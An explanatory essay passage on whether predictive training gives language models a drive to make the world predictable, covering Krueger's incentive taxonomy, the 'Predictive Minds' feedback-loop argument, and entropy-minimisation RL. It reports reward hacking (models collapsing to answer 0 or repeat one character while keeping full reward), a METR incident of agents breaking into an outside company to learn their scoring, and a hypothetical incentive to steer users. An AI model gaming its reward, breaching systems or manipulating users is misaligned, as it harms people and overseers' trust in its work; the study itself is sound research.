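Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of incentives that people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show that behavior more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In the guessing test, the incentive to shift the data was present for every learner, but ordinary training hid it and population-based training revealed it.

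The learner in the guessing test didn't represent what it was doing, because it consisted of only two adjustable numbers. It had no model of the next round and no aim. Population-based training kept the learners that happened to be in easier conditions.

The AI in the bank example is at the other extreme, because Oesterheld and colleagues assume that it knows how readers will react and chooses its forecast on that basis. This AI could look for new ways to make the world predictable, whereas the two-number learner could only raise a guess. So evidence that selection on accuracy shifts the data doesn't show that a system is trying to shift it.

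For the same reason, we can infer little about a trained model's goals from a low training loss. The model might predict well without having any preference about how its future predictions turn out. A score-maximizing forecaster must have such a preference, but training on fixed text neither requires nor rewards one.

### The missing part of the loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, nevertheless think a language model is close to being an active-inference agent. They compare its training to perception, since both improve a generative model by reducing the difference between predicted and actual input. They also use the comparison to explain why language models state falsehoods as fact. The model is like someone whose only experience of the world is overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, places and speakers. If this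 listener heard a line about drawing a sword, they would have no fixed standpoint from which to tell whether it came from a history, a fantasy novel or a video game.

They regard a model's output as action because it affects the world even though the model has no body. People carry out plans the model writes, other software takes its text as input, web pages reproduce it, and readers pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects show up in text that developers later use for training.

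What Kulveit and colleagues find missing is a fast connection from these actions back to perception. An animal sees the effects of its movements at once. A new generation of language models came along only about once a year when they were writing, and developers made little use of the effects of the previous model's outputs in training it. A model could observe some effects within a conversation or through a web search, but this didn't change the model itself. They expected the loop to close in one or more of these ways, from loosest to tightest:

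1. A model's published output becomes part of the training data for the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. The model updates continuously on its own outputs and users' responses.

Successive models would also have to be similar enough for a later one to recognize an earlier one's actions as its own. Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop would make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

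The prediction that models will have a drive to make the world predictable goes further than their argument supports. Suppose this year's model writes recipes in a very regular style, the recipes spread across the web, and next year's model finds the web easier to predict. That influence is real, and the style may grow stronger as each model learns from the last. But this year's model has finished training, so next year's low loss doesn't reward it for writing the recipes. To favor models that make the web predictable, developers would have to choose between lines of models by how well each predicted newly collected text, which would be population-based training with very long intervals.

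Continuous learning has the same problem. In the guessing test, the ordinary learner's guess changed the next number, and the learner then trained on that number. It still guessed zero, because each adjustment took the latest number as given. Besides this feedback loop, a learner also needs something to credit its earlier outputs for making later input predictable. Reinforcement learning can do this, as it did with the SMiRL and IC2 agents, and so can selection or a model that already plans to make its input predictable.

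Giovanni Pezzulo and others object that living things acquire their models by interacting purposefully with their surroundings, which gives them a sense of what matters. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference between living things and AI models may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's outputs and its later inputs tightens. That could be true of the information a model has about its effects, but a model could have a great deal of that information without any preference for predictable effects.

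Agents designed around active inference don't have this gap, since they observe the result of each move and use it to plan the next one. But they work on a much smaller scale, in tasks like Torresan and colleagues' grid, and in 2026 theorists were still working on how to calculate expected free energy. These agents are evidence about the theory more than about what a highly capable system would do.

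METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the language-model agents that broke into an outside company seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored. Instrumental convergence explains this at least as well as a drive to minimize surprise by reducing uncertainty about the scoring, because the agents had an assigned task, and understanding the scoring could help with almost any task that has a score. The incident is therefore weak evidence about systems without goals.

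### Language models trained to be confident

Ordinary training on text doesn't let a model make its input easier to predict, but some researchers have let models do something similar with their own output. The model writes an answer to a question and is rewarded based on how confident it was while writing, without any feedback on whether the answer was right. Since the model both produces and predicts the text, it can reduce the entropy as well as the divergence.

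Several groups found that this improved reasoning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* reports substantial gains on difficult math, physics and coding tasks from reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* focuses on "semantic entropy", which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Reducing it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on math tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains after only about ten training steps on a single unlabeled example.

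It isn't obvious why training a model to be more confident should improve its math, but part of the gain comes from better formatting and instruction-following. According to *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), some of the models started at or near zero because they followed instructions poorly, so they had a lot of room to improve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found little benefit for models already trained to follow instructions.

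The rest seems to come from making the model commit to answers it already favored. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related reward, in which the model answers a question many times and earns a point for each answer that agrees with the majority. Each round of training, if carried to its limit, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2.72 and the most common answer starts with a probability of 40%, its probability rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. This is helpful if the answer is right and harmful if it is wrong, but the reward is the same in both cases.

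He and colleagues checked this by training a small model on one math problem at a time, rewarding it for low entropy. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Some improvement carried over between problems. When they trained the model on problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems, on which its confidence was a better guide to the right answer.

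### The machine's dark room

With longer training, many of these models found something close to a dark room. He et al. compared five confidence or agreement rewards on a larger set of math problems. At first, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself did at least as well as one rewarded for correct answers. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They adjusted four main training settings, but nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one they found lasted about 1,000 steps.

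How a model failed depended on which measure of certainty was rewarded. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote less and less. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have a joint probability of about 0.00003, so the reward strongly favors short answers. When the reward was low average entropy per token, the model padded its answers with repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models declined more slowly when the reward was for agreement or for "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.

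The same thing happened with programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers from models trained with certainty rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. The models' entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, and they repeated themselves much more often. The comparison model, trained with a widely used reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, still wrote about 5,300 tokens per answer and had an entropy of 0.92.

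Entropy can also fall sharply when a model is rewarded for correct answers, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, so a drop in entropy doesn't by itself show that the model is avoiding the problem. The clearer sign is that its output stops depending on the question, which is the closest a language model can get to staying in a dark, silent room. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained to minimize entropy produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates.

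*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded on science questions for agreeing with its own majority answer. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It received full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer. The model could still solve these problems, but its training no longer rewarded it for basing its final answer on the solution.

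Collapse can be avoided in some setups. He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoided it, and *Two is better than one* (2026) proposes combining a reward for the answer with a reward for the full response, a method it calls collapse-free. These methods limit how far the model can move toward certainty or make certainty harder to reach through shortcuts, but they don't make certainty equivalent to correctness. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes, a confidence reward is useful only as long as confidence and correctness are correlated.

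None of the collapsed models made the world more predictable. The questions they received stayed as varied as before, and the models ignored them, much as an agent in the busy room can turn away from the particles. The reward depended only on the models' own words, so it didn't encourage them to do more. If the reward had instead depended on how well a model predicted its users' replies over a long conversation, repeating one character might still have worked, since most people would soon stop replying or complain in much the same way. Steering users toward subjects on which they always say the same thing might also have worked, so that reward would give a model an incentive to influence people that training on fixed text doesn't provide.
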